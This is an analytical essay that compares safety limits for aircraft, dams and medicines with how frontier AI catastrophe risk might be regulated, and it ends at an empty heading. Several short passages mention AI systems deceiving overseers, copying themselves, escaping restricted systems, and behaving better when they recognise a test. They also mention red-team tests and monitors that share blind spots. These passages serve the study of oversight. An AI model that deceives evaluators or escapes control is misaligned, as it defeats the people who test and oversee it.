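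| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The numbers are orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a calculated chance of three in a billion for a catastrophic failure. The scale's highest category, "multiple deaths", means two or more, so the same limit applies whether a failure kills two people or 500. The Dutch nuclear limit, by contrast, becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. The aviation scale therefore gives no guidance on how rare a disaster should be if it could kill hundreds of millions.

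### Where the billion came from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s, while they were assessing Concorde. They started from the accident record, which showed about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and concluded that all such faults together should cause fewer than

1/1,000,000 × 0.1 = 1/10,000,000 severe accidents per flight hour.

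Checking this total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators thought impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it since. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in that time, each can have a probability of at most about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

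Neither derivation fits modern fleets well. On the same assumptions, a type with 5,000 aircraft would fly about 500 million hours and have about 50 catastrophic failures if all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit. The FAA warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculation of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed using it and the accompanying engineering rules have proved acceptably safe.

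A regulator could not repeat the British derivation for AI catastrophe, because there is no accident rate to start from. The number of ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe is also unknown, and nobody has grounds for assuming it is 100.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a system for that long. Engineers combine the chances of more common failures, as they do for reactors. Suppose a backup part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed without anyone noticing, and the main part fails once in a million flight hours. The chance of losing both is then

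1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculation shows. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft can survive. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, they must treat them as a single failure. Separate rules cover a few hazards, such as a bursting engine rotor.

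The requirement is older than the numerical limits. A regulator could apply something like it to AI more easily than the 1 in a billion limit, because it does not need an estimate of the overall risk. A developer might have to show that no single training error or stolen password could lead to mass deaths. Two AI monitors built from the same model would probably count as one safeguard, since they could share a blind spot. Proving that safeguards are independent would still be difficult.

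### The risk of flying as a whole

The 1 in a billion limit leaves out most of what makes flying dangerous, including pilot error, bad weather and sabotage, so the actual risk is much higher. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization counted four fatal accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.

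Since one crash can change a year's figures substantially, a longer period gives a better estimate. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. (IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 to ICAO's four, probably in part because it includes some unscheduled flights.) It puts the average risk of death for someone on board at 0.12 per million flights, or about 1 in 8 million. At that rate, a person who takes eight flights a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, the level that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable.

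If an average flight lasts about two hours, IATA's figure equals 60 in a billion per flight hour. Citing 1 in a billion as the risk society accepts from flying therefore understates that risk by a factor of about 60. The record is still very good by the standards of the 1960s. Fatal accidents from all causes now happen about once in 11 million flight hours, slightly less often than the British regulators were prepared to allow from faulty systems alone.

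### How regulators handle software

Engineers can calculate failure rates for pumps and sensors because these parts wear out or break at measurable rates. Software instead fails because of design errors, and Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for these. They also cannot test every case, because complex systems have too many possible states.

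Regulators therefore assign software a level of development rigour instead of a failure probability. The FAA accepts an industry standard called DO-178C, which has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software that cannot affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62 and Level D has 26, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). For example, developers must trace each requirement through to the code and the tests, and people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks.

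Rushby pointed out a puzzle in this system. The permitted failure rates differ by factors of a hundred, but the software levels differ only in how much evidence of correctness they demand. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra work raises confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then

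chance of no failure in n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that the software has no faults, is 99%, and that faulty software would fail once in 10,000 flights. The chance of getting through 1,000 flights without a failure is about 99.9%. Over a million flights it falls to 99%, but it never drops below that no matter how many more flights there are, because fault-free software would not fail.

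Test flights alone cannot justify much confidence, since a manufacturer may make only 1,000 before approval and the fleet may later make hundreds of millions of flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that certification works in stages. The early evidence has to support only the first few months of service with a small fleet, and a clean record in those months helps justify the next period with a larger one. They offered this as a theory to be tested, but it explains how regulators can approve an aircraft without evidence covering its whole life.

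Like aircraft software, AI would fail dangerously because of flaws in how it was made, not because parts wore out. Aviation regulators already impose strict rules on software without first estimating how likely it is to fail, which supports strict control of AI. Critics who say that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable would need to explain why that matters more for AI. But the same practice argues against holding AI to 1 in a billion, since regulators do not require anyone to demonstrate that figure for aircraft software.

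Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for frontier AI. Developers would define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger safety measures), and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Copying DO-178C itself would be harder because it depends on detailed written requirements that engineers can trace to particular pieces of code, and developers train a frontier model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

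### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on software error. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

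The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The single-failure rule applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had kept MCAS outside it by classing an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, later found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

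After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying, although it estimated that the unmodified design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It also limited MCAS to acting once each time the nose rose too high, and ensured that pilots could always overpower it with the control column. The FAA required new pilot training.

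Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out one of Congress's instructions by putting more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times. The FAA now advises manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and can act on it in time, and to use simulators or test flights for this in complex cases. The agency still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error.

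MCAS mostly did what its designers had specified. Rushby had noted that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, and a developer can meet those in full and still produce something dangerous. The central mistake was a judgement about how severe a failure would be, made by a company that wanted to spare its customers the cost of extra pilot training. An AI developer that decides for itself whether its model could cause a catastrophe has a similar conflict of interest. The FAA also relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its checking. Rushby saw merit in this because insiders know their systems well and add manpower, but the MAX shows that it can go badly wrong.

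### Learning from crashes

Aviation became safe partly by investigating its failures. The risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to ScienceBlog's *Airline Safety Continues to Improve, New MIT Study Shows*. The FAA's 2024 rule responds to recommendations that investigators made after earlier accidents, including the 1994 crash of a USAir 737 whose rudder had jammed and the 2000 loss of an Alaska Airlines jet after a worn part failed in its tail. The FAA took 25 years to put the rudder recommendations, made in 1999, into this rule. Many lessons are lost when reports aren't completed. IATA found that for the years 2019 to 2023, countries had completed only 63% of accident reports as international rules require.

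Critics of the comparison with AI argue that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would leave little chance to learn from it. Staged approval has the same problem. A hidden fault in a new airliner may destroy one or two aircraft before regulators ground the rest, but if an AI system's first serious failure is global, a clean record up to that point offers little protection.

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online survey of safety limits in many industries, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if there is no second chance, people should accept much less risk than they would from a collapsing skyscraper. That seems right, but regulators wrote many of aviation's precautions after crashes had shown them what to guard against. Without similar knowledge about AI, a strict regulator could impose expensive rules and still miss the fault that leads to catastrophe.

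This difficulty is less serious if smaller AI failures come first and have the same causes as the large one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects at least one smaller AI disaster by 2050, which might provide some of the missing lessons. A system that behaved well under supervision until it could escape control would provide far fewer. Regulators would also need time to act on any warning. Rushby attributes part of aviation's success to slow change, with 10 to 20 years between generations of aircraft, while AI companies release new frontier models within months of each other. Taking more care beforehand could therefore mean slowing those releases as well as testing each model more thoroughly.

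## How dam safety applies limits to expert judgment

Dam safety is the closest precedent for acting on numbers like those in surveys about AI. Federal dam engineers in the United States estimate a dam's chance of failing largely by judgment and then compare it with a numerical guideline. An owner can't work out that chance from the dam's own record because most large dams never fail. Each also stands on different ground, so engineers can't learn about one dam from another as readily as they can with airliners of the same type, which are nearly identical.

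Two federal agencies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers, do most of this work, and both judge their own structures. Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. The Corps builds and runs dams and levees across the country. Federal agencies own 3% of the more than 91,000 dams in the national inventory, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), and states regulate most of the others. State regulators rely mainly on physical inspections, so the figures below cover a small share of American dams, including some of the largest.

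### The line on the chart

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) contain two main figures. A dam's yearly chance of failure should be below about 1 in 10,000, and its expected loss of life should be below 0.001 a year, or one life per thousand years. The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the number of deaths, so the second figure becomes the stricter one when a failure would kill more than 10 people:

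highest yearly chance of failure = 0.001 / deaths

A dam that could kill 100 people has a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times looser than the Dutch nuclear limit for the same number of deaths. The dam limit follows the less steep kind of F–N curve, with an exponent of 1. It falls to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths and stays there for higher death tolls.

Reclamation defends its guideline of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with the overall death rate. About 0.9% of Americans died in 2019, roughly 90 times the guideline, so a dam at the guideline adds little to the risk people nearby already face. The agency makes no claim about how much risk society should accept in general.

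The Corps uses the same basic thresholds but applies the 1 in 10,000 figure to the person most at risk. It plots a true F–N curve, which combines all the ways a dam could fail, while Reclamation plots each way of failing as a separate point and adds a marker for the total. The two charts convey basically the same information, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a training manual it shares with the Corps.

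The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) set similar limits in its 2003 guidelines and made them ten times stricter for new dams than for existing ones. It replaced the guidelines with a new edition in 2022.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Reclamation and the Corps | ANCOLD 2003, existing dams | ANCOLD 2003, new dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
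| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

ANCOLD's risk limit for existing dams gets no stricter beyond 100 deaths. In 1994 the strictest limit was 1 in a million a year, but in 2003 the committee loosened it to 1 in 100,000, which it judged the lowest risk anyone could realistically assure. Many old dams were built with poor technology, and the only alternative to the looser limit was to abandon them. The dam regulator in New South Wales likewise puts little confidence in estimates below 1 in 100,000 a year.

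If a dam's failure could kill more than 1,000 people but its estimated chance is below 1 in a million, the Corps and the New South Wales regulator weigh the costs and benefits of further work case by case. Reclamation used to do the same, but since 2022 it has asked its engineers to look for practicable improvements at every dam, and to look harder as the possible death toll rises. The American agencies declined to name a death toll that would be unacceptable at any probability, because such a rule could force them to close extremely valuable dams. Dam practice therefore doesn't support the view that some disasters are so bad that no chance of them is tolerable.

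### Assessing one dam

An assessment starts with a way the dam could fail. A common one is internal erosion, in which water seeping through an earth dam carries soil away. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Internal Erosion of Earth Dams* explains that the seepage can hollow out a tunnel from the downstream side back towards the reservoir, and that the dam can breach when the tunnel gets there. Robbins and Griffiths (2018) attribute 46% of historical embankment dam failures to internal erosion and note that it is often completely undetectable.

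The team reads the dam's design, construction and monitoring records and describes how the failure would unfold at that site. Reclamation wants definite statements such as "no filter stops the soil", without "could" or "would", so that engineers can give each one a probability. The statements become the branches of an event tree. The following example uses invented numbers for an old earth dam above a town.

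| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Seepage begins to carry soil away in a given year | 0.002 |
| No filter layer stops the soil | 0.9 |
| The tunnel stays open and grows | 0.5 |
| Operators fail to stop the erosion in time | 0.1 |
| The dam breaches | 0.9 |

The yearly chance of failure by this route is

0.002 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000081

or about 1 in 12,000.

The team then estimates deaths. Reclamation's usual method takes the severity of the flood and the warning time, and reads a death rate from curves based on about 60 past floods. None of those floods suddenly swamped a very large city, so for such places the agency sometimes adds a computer simulation. Suppose 1,000 people live in the flood's path and 4% of them would die. The expected loss is

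40 × 0.000081 = 0.0032 lives a year.

The dam passes the first test, since 1 in 12,000 is below 1 in 10,000, but its expected loss of life is more than three times the guideline. To meet that guideline when a failure would kill 40 people, the chance of failure should be below 1 in 40,000. The team repeats the work for floods, earthquakes and other causes, and usually adds the results to get the dam's total risk.

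### From words to probabilities

Some of the probabilities in the event tree are based on data. Slides from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020) call the start of erosion the key step in the tree and give typical rates for it, based on about 12,600 combined years of operation at the Bureau of Reclamation's dams. Flood and earthquake specialists estimate those hazards separately, before the team meets. For most other steps, the team relies on expert elicitation, a structured method for getting probability estimates from specialists.

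For the fourth step, in which operators fail to stop the erosion, the engineers first list what makes failure more likely, such as a remote site with nobody on watch at night, and what makes it less likely, such as good instruments and a stockpile of gravel. They start from a historical rate if they have one, or from 0.5, which favors neither outcome, and move up or down according to the list. They convert words to probabilities using a scale long used in American dam safety, in which "likely" means 0.9, "unlikely" 0.1, "very unlikely" 0.01 and "virtually impossible" 0.001.

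If four engineers give answers near 0.1 and a fifth says 0.4, the facilitator would probably record a value near 0.1 with a range. Reclamation advises following the majority and giving outliers less weight. The facilitator can challenge an unreasonable answer, and should stop the session if the team keeps misreading the evidence. This process produces more coherent numbers than a survey would, but it gives the facilitator a lot of influence, and the outlier may be the only engineer who has noticed a problem.

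Teams show their uncertainty on the chart as bands around the total. If the engineers think the yearly chance of erosion starting could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.008, the chance of failure runs from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,000, a band that crosses the example dam's limit. Reclamation used to calculate these bands in a spreadsheet, but found staff treated the results as objective science and hesitated to change them even when the results looked wrong. Teams now choose the bands themselves.

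Reclamation also asks how confident the team is in its estimate. Confidence is high when new information is unlikely to change the result in a way that matters. When the estimated risk is high and confidence is low, engineers usually investigate first, for example by drilling into the dam. If they are confident that the risk is high, they move on to reducing it.

### Estimates that no record can confirm

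The example dam has about a 99% chance of surviving a century. A dam ten times as dangerous would have a 92% chance, so a hundred years without a failure would barely help anyone distinguish the two. Reclamation can't learn much from its dams as a group either, because if all 360 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, one would fail about every 28 years.

In data compiled in the 1980s, American dams failed at a rate of about 1.4 per 10,000 dam-years. Later research found a rate of about 0.8 per 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. Both rates are close to the guideline, so the guideline can't be wildly out of line with experience. But the American figure mostly reflects small earth dams in the eastern states, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a particular large dam in the West.

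Critics object that engineering judgment is fallible and prone to bias. The Bureau of Reclamation replies that its engineers judge simple physical events, and that an error of "a factor of two or three" should seldom change a decision. That defence is reasonable for deciding which dams to repair first, but weaker for a dam near the limit. An error slightly larger than threefold would change whether the example dam passes. Errors can also compound. If a team underestimates the probability on each of five branches by a factor of two, its final estimate will be too low by a factor of 32.

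Reclamation guards against this by not basing decisions on the estimate alone. Its engineers must write a "dam safety case", a documented argument that reconciles the estimate with the dam's design, condition and behaviour. Whether the estimate falls above or below the line does not by itself settle whether to make repairs. Still, both agencies routinely spend public money based on probabilities that nobody can ever verify.

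### Dams that stay open above the line

Owners seldom empty a reservoir as soon as an assessment comes out badly, because towns and farms depend on the water and a permanent repair can take years to design and build. Reclamation rates the dam's priority on a five-level scale, from immediate to low, based on the size of the risk, the dam's condition, the team's confidence and any sign that a failure has begun. The example dam would probably get the middle rating, because its risk is above the guideline but nobody has seen soil in the seepage.

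In the meantime the agency considers interim measures. Cheaper ones include closer monitoring, evacuation exercises and stockpiling emergency material at the dam. Restricting the reservoir's level is among the most expensive because it sacrifices water or power. Interim measures need not bring the risk below the guideline, but for the eventual repair the agency usually aims for a tenth of the guideline or less, to allow for new houses downstream or higher estimates of future floods. If a dam is deteriorating quickly, managers can act at once without the usual deliberation.

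Reclamation is stricter about new risks. It wants a new dam to be comfortably below the guideline from the start, and it generally rejects changes that would add significant risk to an existing dam unless engineers can offset the increase.

The difference between existing and proposed dams affects what the comparison implies for AI. A model that millions of people already use resembles an existing dam, whose owner would restrict its use and schedule repairs. A more powerful model still in development is closer to a proposed dam, and dam practice would require its builder to show that the risk is low before going ahead. The rules for new dams therefore give supporters of strict control a much better precedent than the rules for existing ones.

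### What the assessments missed at Oroville

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest in the United States. The state's Department of Water Resources owns it, and state and federal agencies regulate it. On February 7, 2017, water got through cracks and joints in the main spillway's concrete chute, lifted part of the slab and eroded the weak rock underneath. Over the next few days, managers limited the flow down the chute, partly to protect the power station from flooding, although engineers and geologists advised against letting the lake rise. The lake spilled over the emergency spillway for the first time and eroded the hillside so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate. The dam held, but repairs cost more than $1 billion.

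In 2004, 2009 and 2014, teams of experts looked for ways the dam could fail. The first two teams found nothing of concern in either spillway. The third essentially identified both failures that began in 2017 but ruled them out, according to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the incident. The third team believed that the rock would resist erosion, although geologists had described it correctly in 1948 and 1961. It also asked mainly whether a spillway failure would empty the reservoir, and so overlooked the harm a failure could do without emptying it. Inspectors had seen cracks and heavy flow from the drains since 1969 and had come to regard both as normal.

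The teams made these mistakes before doing any arithmetic, and careful expert estimates for the other branches of an event tree can't make up for a branch the team has dismissed. The forensic team added that a single chain of events can oversimplify accidents in which several parts of a system interact, and that the assessments ignored the owner's culture and how its managers made decisions. Reclamation has since begun to assess incidents that stop short of a breach. AI developers who test for a fixed list of dangers could make the same mistake as the Oroville teams.

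### How far AI estimates resemble these

Experts who forecast AI catastrophe or a dam's failure are judging an event that has not happened, so nobody can check their forecasts against a record of the same event. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also debated their reasons, much as a team assessing a dam does.

Dam engineers have far more evidence than people estimating AI risk. They understand how water moves soil, and they can compare a dam with thousands of others and with many past failures. They also break the question into physical steps, so a sceptic can dispute one step and perhaps settle the dispute by drilling a test hole. The surveys of AI researchers mostly asked for a single number covering every route to disaster. AI researchers could draw an event tree, with branches for a model deceiving its overseers or copying itself, but they have no historical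 rates for most of those steps and no established theory for estimating them.

Under Reclamation's approach to existing dams, the AI estimates would count as high risk with low confidence. The usual response would be to investigate urgently and take interim precautions where practicable. That is less than many supporters of strict control want, but much stronger than waiting for better estimates before acting.

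Dam engineers lose some of their advantage when they try something new. At Teton Dam in Idaho, Reclamation's designers dug deep trenches into fractured rock and filled them with soil that water could easily erode. The design was new, but it looked like trenches the agency had used many times, so nobody immediately saw the danger. The dam collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was first being filled, killing 11 people.

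## How medicines are approved without a numerical limit

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and dams all have figures for judging risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold, has no such general figure. It approved one cancer drug that killed about 4% of the patients in its trials, while a vaccine left the market over a treatable complication in about one infant in 10,000. Medicines are still the usual model for approval before release, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

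### What a company has to show

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug, mainly for children with sore throats. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that drugs work. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating AI in a similar way, and recounts this history to support its view that AI today is roughly where drugs were in the 1930s.

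Every drug can do harm, so under drug law a company demonstrates safety by showing that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, as FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, what the new drug adds and whether doctors can manage its dangers. They set out their reasoning in a standard format, but their judgment is qualitative and specific to each drug.

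The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which covers the disease, the patients, the dose and how patients take the drug. If a drug is too risky to approve for everyone with a disease, the FDA may approve it only for the sickest patients or at a lower dose. It may also refuse a drug that some patients would gladly take, if the drug would do more harm than good overall and nobody can predict who would benefit. For opioid painkillers, it also considers the harm to people who might misuse pills prescribed to someone else.

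The evidence comes from trials that the company runs and pays for. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, described the stages in a podcast interview (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, *AI Testing and Evaluation*). The first trials usually give the drug to healthy volunteers and look for toxic effects. The next ones involve patients and begin to test whether the drug works. Large randomised trials follow, in which some patients get the drug and others don't. Few people are exposed at the start, and a drug that looks dangerous can be dropped before the larger trials.

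### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25

RotaShield, approved in August 1998, was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Some infants soon developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself and becomes blocked. With prompt treatment almost all infants recover fully, though some need surgery. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. In October 1999 the government's vaccine advisers stopped recommending it and the manufacturer withdrew it. The advisers judged the complication too serious given that American doctors could prevent most of the severe effects of rotavirus by giving children fluids.

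Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market despite a higher risk. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and the manufacturer withdrew it three months later because three trial patients had developed a rare brain infection. Two died and the third was severely disabled, according to FDA (2006). MedLink, a neurology reference, gives the estimated risk as 1 in 1,000, based on just over 3,000 trial patients. In June 2006 the FDA let sales resume for patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Every patient had to join a monitoring programme and sign a consent form before each monthly infusion, according to VA (2008), the American health service for veterans. After two more patients developed the infection in 2008, VA doctors received a notice that the presumed risk was still 1 in 1,000, and the drug stayed on sale.

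Some cancer drugs are far more dangerous. In 1992 the FDA approved aldesleukin for kidney cancer that had spread, a disease that killed most patients within about a year and barely responded to chemotherapy. According to the drug's label, the treatment killed 11 of 255 trial patients, or about 4%. Tumours shrank or disappeared in 37 others, some of whom lived for years. The label restricts the drug to patients with healthy hearts and lungs, in hospitals with intensive care.

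| Product | Who takes it | Serious harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | Healthy infants | 1 to 2 extra bowel obstructions per 10,000, mostly treatable | Withdrawn |
| Natalizumab | Multiple sclerosis patients for whom other drugs have failed | About 1 brain infection per 1,000, often fatal or disabling | Withdrawn, then restored with restrictions |
| Aldesleukin | Patients with advanced kidney cancer | About 4 deaths per 100 | Approved for use in hospitals |

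The risk of death from aldesleukin is within the 1% to 5% range that sceptics often give for AI catastrophe, so a percentage alone cannot settle whether a drug regulator would accept a risk. The patients' circumstances mostly explain why aldesleukin's risk was accepted and RotaShield's was not. Aldesleukin patients were dying, had almost no alternative and could refuse the drug, and those who took the risk were also the ones who might live longer. Infants who received RotaShield were healthy, most would never have become seriously ill from rotavirus, and their parents decided for them.

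By this reasoning, the public's situation with AI is closer to that of the infants. Most people do not face a fatal threat that only a more powerful model could avert, and they can use existing models instead of the next one. Nobody has asked for their consent, and a person who never uses AI would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably take a 4% risk for an AI that could find a cure. But no regulator could confine an AI catastrophe to people who had accepted the risk, as the FDA can confine a dangerous drug to the patients who want it.

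### The rule of three

Trials can miss rare harms even when companies run them well. Suppose n patients take a drug and none of them has a particular complication. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually look for the highest risk that would still produce this clean result at least 5% of the time. They set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

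n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if 300 patients show no cases of a side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

About 7,000 infants received RotaShield before it went on sale. Even if none of them had developed a bowel obstruction, the trials could have ruled out only risks above about 1 in 2,300, several times the vaccine's actual risk. Across 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, obstructions were more common among vaccinated infants (5 of 10,054) than among those who received a placebo (1 of 4,633), but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer listed the complication on the package insert, and the problem came to light through the side-effect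 reports that the government encouraged doctors to submit.

The rule also understates how many patients a trial needs when a complication has other causes. Even without a vaccine, between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000 infants have this kind of bowel obstruction in their first year, so researchers have to detect an increase rather than a single case. The trial of a later vaccine, RotaTeq, involved 71,725 infants and found no significant increase within 42 days (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). Half the infants received the vaccine, so a risk like RotaShield's would have added only about four to seven cases.

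A few cases are not enough to estimate a risk precisely either. The three natalizumab cases, among about 3,000 patients, were consistent with a true risk from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 350. Doctors later learned that the risk varied greatly between patients. By 2012 the FDA estimated it at about 1 in 90 for people who had antibodies to the virus responsible, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had used natalizumab for more than two years.

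### Why a trial cannot rule out a global catastrophe

The rule of three requires many patients who face the same risk independently, so that researchers can count the failures and stop the trial. A worldwide catastrophe would affect everyone at once, so there would be no control group, and the first failure would be the disaster the trial was meant to prevent.

The rule of three gives only a weak bound on AI risk when it is applied to model releases instead of patients. If developers had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, the upper bound would be 3% per release, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 releases. The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk. Unlike doses of a drug, which are chemically identical, each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last, and the danger is thought to grow with capability.

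Developers can still test the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, for example by checking thousands of times whether a model helps with a dangerous experiment or tries to get out of a restricted computer system. Such tests produce real failure rates, but they can miss dangers, as the assessments at Oroville did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. The language models of the time made little difference to the plans. The paper raises the question of whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or a different way to use the models. Someone would still have to combine the results of such tests into an estimate of the overall risk, much as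 engineers do for a reactor.

### Whether slow approval costs lives

Many economists think the FDA is too cautious. Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because a drug that kills people makes headlines, while patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. High costs can also keep companies from developing a drug at all, as Carpenter acknowledged in his interview.

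*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in America each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. The law may have caused the fall, but the number had begun to drop before 1962, and drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had not passed the same law. Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that made companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000 years. The benefit figure is indirect because it was converted from economic gains, not calculated by counting patients.

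RotaShield's withdrawal may have done more harm than the vaccine did. At the time, rotavirus killed more than 400,000 children a year, about 1 in 300 of all children born, and nearly all of the deaths were in poor countries. A vaccine that prevented even a tenth of those deaths would have saved several lives for each bowel obstruction it caused. The American decision was defensible for American infants, but health officials elsewhere could hardly promote a vaccine that the United States had abandoned, and new rotavirus vaccines did not arrive until the mid-2000s.

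Defenders of the FDA reply that hurried reviews do harm too. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of their data. In his interview, Carpenter argued more broadly that patients and doctors can't easily tell from experience whether a drug works. Without a regulator able to block sales, he said, companies would run fewer rigorous trials, and people would have less reason to trust any drug. The FDA has also tried to speed up reviews for serious diseases, for example by accepting evidence that a drug shrinks tumours before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

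The strongest conclusion from this debate is that one level of strictness does not suit every disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would be best for patients. Trials usually allow a 2.5% risk. They favoured more than 20% for pancreatic cancer and less than 2.5% for some less deadly conditions.

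Delaying AI could do similar harm if a more capable model would speed up medical research, although that benefit is hard to value. But doctors stopped giving RotaShield within a year, which ended the harm, whereas a global catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### What an FDA for AI could borrow

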